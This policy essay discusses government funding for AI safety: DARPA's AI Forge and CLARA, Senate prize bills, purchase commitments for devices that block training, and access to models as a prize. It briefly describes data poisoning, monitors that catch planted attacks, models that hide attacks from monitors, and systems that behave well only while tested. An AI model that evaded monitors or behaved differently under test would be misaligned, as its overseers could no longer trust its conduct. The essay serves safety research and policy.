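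According to DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), each team can receive up to $2 million over two years, paid as it reaches agreed milestones. Only the best team at each of two hackathons gets a bonus, and the two bonuses together can't exceed $60,000, or 3% of one team's maximum. Teams must publish their software as open source and pay for computing from their own budgets. DARPA planned to start work on 22 June 2026.

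### What a military sponsor changes

With AI Forge, DARPA ultimately wants "American AI dominance" to rest on systems that are "as secure and reliable as they are capable". Erwin Gianchandani, an assistant director at NSF, expects the program to "propel advancements in AI capabilities" for national security. A sponsor with these aims might not pay for the same tools as a civilian one.

Research on military AI will probably carry over to civilian systems on many topics. A method that finds a hidden trigger in a military model should also work on a hospital's, and both DARPA programs require open-source release, so the hospital could use it. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the program a crucial step toward getting alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) into government and military systems. A sponsor that also operates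 the systems can install the resulting tools itself, but the AI Cyber Challenge was meant to protect water plants and hospitals, which its sponsor did not run.

The sponsor's needs are clearest where safety can conflict with performance. One of the original challenges concerned continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from new data after deployment. An attacker can exploit this by feeding the system false data. DARPA took the position that the operational benefits outweigh the risks and asked researchers to make continual learning secure, though a cautious buyer might decide not to use such systems yet. It also wanted sandboxes that contain an AI agent without making the mission less effective. Checking every action before the agent takes it could be too slow, so DARPA suggested checking only the high-stakes ones in advance.

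These requests make sense for someone who has decided to deploy the system, and deployers are more likely to adopt a safeguard that is cheap to run. But a researcher whose method makes a system safer and somewhat slower would have trouble winning this money, even if a hospital would accept the delay.

The greater concern is earlier deployment. DARPA expects AI Forge to speed up adoption of AI by industry and federal agencies. One of Grosof's examples for CLARA is a targeting system with a built-in rule against firing when a school bus is too close. Suppose an air force starts using such a system a year earlier because of a proof that it follows the rule. The proof covers what the system does after it detects a school bus, but not whether its camera mistakes the bus for a truck. People near the target would then be exposed to the camera's errors a year sooner, possibly before a safeguard against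 them exists.

Talk of dominance may also make rival states hurry, which could cancel part of the safety gain. This risk is hard to attribute to one research program, since the United States and China would still compete without it. Military sponsorship probably affects the timing of deployment more than the science.

Civilian agencies could fund what the military leaves out, especially safeguards that reduce performance somewhat. Britain already has two suitable bodies, the AI Security Institute and ARIA. The institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million in research grants, and by February 2026 contributions from partners including OpenAI and Microsoft had raised the fund to £27 million. ARIA set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a program on proving mathematically that AI systems stay within agreed limits. Its goal resembles CLARA's, but it doesn't involve targeting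 systems. Neither program depends on a contest, but if outsiders become able to measure how well one of their methods works, the government could hold a contest to find the best version.

### Two bills in Congress

Two US bills would create new AI prizes but offer very different amounts for safety. The smaller is S.3336, the U.S. Senate's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by Maggie Hassan and Jim Banks. It would authorize $10 million for 2026 through 2030 and require the Department of Homeland Security to start at least one prize competition in interpretability and one in adversarial robustness within 270 days of enactment.

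The $10 million is about a third of the prize money in the AI Cyber Challenge, and it is spread over five years and at least two contests. It also has to cover the cost of running the contests, so the prizes would total less than $10 million. DARPA spent nearly four times the prize on running its 2005 driving race. At the same ratio, about $2 million would go to the winners.

The bill's wording on robustness could reward general ability as well as defence, because it calls for "capable artificial intelligence models" that resist attack in at least one high-risk use. The bill leaves the structure to the department, which could avoid this problem by giving every entrant the same model. For interpretability, the department would have to consider how broadly a method applies, its practical value, and whether it is likely to lead to standards. These are good criteria, but each requires expert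 opinion, so the department should also test methods using planted faults or predictions that judges can check.

S.3336 would require a report to Congress within 180 days of the end of the first contest. The report would cover what the results mean for the two fields and what gaps remain. Congress could make it much more useful by also requiring it to cover which winning methods would probably have appeared without the contest, and when.

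The larger bill is S.3809, the U.S. Senate's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), sponsored by Cory Booker, Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich. It would have NSF run prize competitions that pay each winner at least $1 million, and would allow prizes above $50 million. According to LegiList's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), the Senate sent it to committee in February 2026 and the House has an identical version.

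The bill lists 16 categories, including energy, farming and space. The last one covers safety, along with interpretability, privacy and several other topics. The bill requires only one contest, on cancer, with at least $10 million for each winner, so NSF could legally run the program for years without offering a safety prize. The bill provides no money, though NSF could accept donations from companies and other agencies. Judges are barred from considering donations when they pick winners, but donors would still influence which contests take place. Few companies have a commercial reason to pay for safety prizes.

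One advantage of S.3809 for safety is that NSF would have to publish a specific problem, clear targets and the method of checking results before each contest. If Congress made one safety contest compulsory, as it has for cancer, the bill could do more than S.3336 with the same procedure. The $1 million minimum prize would be a drawback for early work, where several $50,000 prizes might attract more new people than one large prize.

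### Public budgets and private spending

Company budgets are far larger than any of these sums. In February 2026 Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year, much of it on data centres. At that rate, it spends the equivalent of S.3336's five-year budget in less than half an hour, and the $159 million for the 12 Genesis awards in about seven hours. According to DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, the agency's earlier AI campaign had invested more than $2 billion since 2018, which is less than four days of Amazon's spending.

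This comparison makes the capability programs look less worrying. The EU's computing award may matter a great deal to Domyn, but it is unlikely to change when the most powerful models arrive, because companies elsewhere are already ahead and spend far more. It would increase exposure to dangerous AI mainly if EUROPA released an open model with a dangerous ability that earlier open models lacked.

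Public money is a much larger share of spending on safety than on capabilities. Ten AI Forge projects at the first cycle's cap would cost $15 million, or 15% of the roughly $100 million a year that IFP estimates for safety research. S.3336 would add about 2%. A government that wants to change the order in which technologies arrive can therefore get more effect per dollar from a safety program than from a capability program. But it also has to find people able to do the work, and doubling the funding won't double their number within a year.

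### A promise to buy

A government can spend a larger budget on a purchase commitment instead of larger grants. In 2009, for example, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries.

Delaney writes in *AI safety prizes* that the most promising candidate is hardware that would let outsiders check how a data centre uses its AI chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has argued for converting data centres so that they can run finished AI models but not train new ones. Delaney suggests a commitment to buy a set number of the devices needed for the conversion, or a prize for a working prototype that meets cost and quality targets.

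A simple calculation shows how large the promise must be. A company has reason to develop the device if

(chance of winning the order) × (number ordered) × (price − cost of making one) > development cost

Suppose development costs $20 million, each device costs $2,000 to make, and a government promises to buy 50,000 if the device works. A company with a 50% chance of success needs a price above $2,800 per device to expect a profit, or $140 million for the whole order. If rivals reduce its chance to 25%, it needs a price above $3,600, or $180 million for the order. More competition makes it more likely that some company succeeds, but each competitor then needs a larger reward.

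The company also has to trust the government to keep its word. A later government could cancel the order or decide the device doesn't quite meet the specification. Putting the money in a separate fund and naming an independent tester in advance would reduce both risks. Small firms may still be unable to raise the $20 million, so Delaney recommends combining payment for results with some funding up front.

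Unlike most safety tools, this kind of device could slow capability research, because a data centre that has it can't train models. If enough data centres installed it, dangerous capabilities would arrive later, so *a* in the exposure test could be negative. Few owners would choose to make their chips less useful, and a contest can't force them to, so a law or an international agreement would have to require the device. Governments may be unwilling to sign an agreement that nobody can check, but a tested device would remove that objection. The best reason to pay for one now is to have it ready if governments decide they want it.

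### Where a specification can be written

A purchase commitment needs a specification that a supplier can't satisfy with a useless product. Delaney thinks this is possible for hardware, and doubts that anyone could write one for alignment. AI control lies somewhere between the two. The requirements in this table are illustrations, with invented figures:

| Product | A requirement that a tester could check | How a product could pass and still fail |
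|---|---|---|
| Device that prevents training | Finished models keep 95% of their speed, training becomes 100 times slower, and experts can't disable the device in a month | Developers find a way of training that the tests didn't cover |
| Secure data centre | A hired team with an employee's access can't copy a model in 90 days | A foreign state has more time and better spies |
| Monitor for AI agents | A weak model catches 90% of a strong model's planted attacks, at no more than 100 false alarms a day | A newer model hides its attacks better |
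| Interpretability tool | It finds planted triggers in 19 of 20 hidden models | Faults that nobody planted look different |
| Aligned AI system | None that experts agree on | The system behaves well only while people are testing it |

The first product could already fail because of how developers now train models. Part of the process is to have models attempt many problems and reward the successful attempts. A data centre that only runs models could generate the attempts and send them elsewhere for the training itself. The specification would therefore have to cover what data leaves the building as well as what the chips can do.

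*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) also proposes purchase commitments for secure data centres where companies could train very large models. These facilities would help prevent model theft, a serious danger because a thief can run a model without the developer's safeguards. But they would also help companies build more powerful models, so a government that pays for one should weigh both effects. It could pay only for the security equipment and leave the company to buy its own chips.

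Delaney's version of the test for monitors limits each entry's computing power and has it use a weak model to watch a strong one. Both limits are useful, especially because they keep the winning monitor cheap enough to run. A buyer should also order the monitor as a service for a few years, with tests against new attacks every few months, instead of paying once for software that will soon be out of date.

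The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have already held a small contest of this type in interpretability, offering $50,000 to people who could work out the hidden trigger in a model. Delaney likes the format because judges can easily check the answer, but warns that the field may move on and make a prize for one approach irrelevant within a year. A large purchase commitment would therefore be a poor choice. Modest prizes with a new task each round would waste less money if researchers changed direction.

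Delaney considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment, which a diverse panel of experts would award once they agreed that somebody had succeeded. He prefers to reward smaller steps, since progress will probably come in many of them. Researchers also need income now, and a small chance of sharing a large prize in 2040 doesn't provide it.

A commenter on Delaney's article proposes awarding prizes in hindsight. For each of ten years, ten successive juries would each award $10 million to whoever did most to make that year go well, with the first jury deciding one year later and the last ten years later. The 100 awards would total $1 billion. The scheme needs no specification, and a late jury would know which ideas had lasted. But juries tend to reward famous people and visible successes, and someone whose work prevented a disaster would have little to show them.

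Delaney also argues that donors whose investments are growing fast should pay later, when their money will buy more. Another commenter points out that this works only if the donor expects higher returns than the researcher does. A government usually can't invest its research budget in shares, so it has little to gain from waiting. It uses a purchase commitment to avoid paying for failure.

### Access to AI models as a reward

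Universities often lack close access to the most advanced models, which money alone may not buy. Kraprayoon proposed a consortium, led by DARPA and NSF, in which companies would supply models and computing credits. In return, the companies would get government-funded researchers working on their problems, early use of the results and full commercial rights. AI Forge, announced a year later, has much the same structure.

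A government could make this access part of the prize. It costs a company relatively little and can be very valuable to a researcher who would otherwise study older or weaker models. The company can also restrict the access to the safety task, while a team can spend cash on anything. Finalists who kept their access for two years after a contest would have a good reason to stay in safety research.

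The kind of access matters as much as the amount. Model credits let a team send questions to a model and read the answers. That is enough to test a monitor, but someone studying why the model gives those answers needs to see its internals. AI Forge offered only cloud access in its first cycle and asked teams to estimate the computing time or model credits they would need. If a company allows only questions and answers, interpretability teams will have to work on open models and hope their methods carry over to the company's model.

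Access also gives the company influence over research that may embarrass it. It could refuse a critic, withdraw a model halfway through a project, or press a team to delay bad news. The company also gains capability, since researchers who study a model closely often learn how to get more out of it. DARPA advertises AI Forge to companies partly as a way to draw on the "brainpower" of leading universities.

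An agency can deal with most of this in the contest rules. It should choose the researchers itself and, before the contest opens, secure access for a fixed period. It should let the company delay publication only for a short security review, perhaps 30 days. It should also ask for access to more than one company's models. Then no single company could stop the work by pulling out, and the agency would learn whether a safety tool built on one developer's model protects people who use another's.
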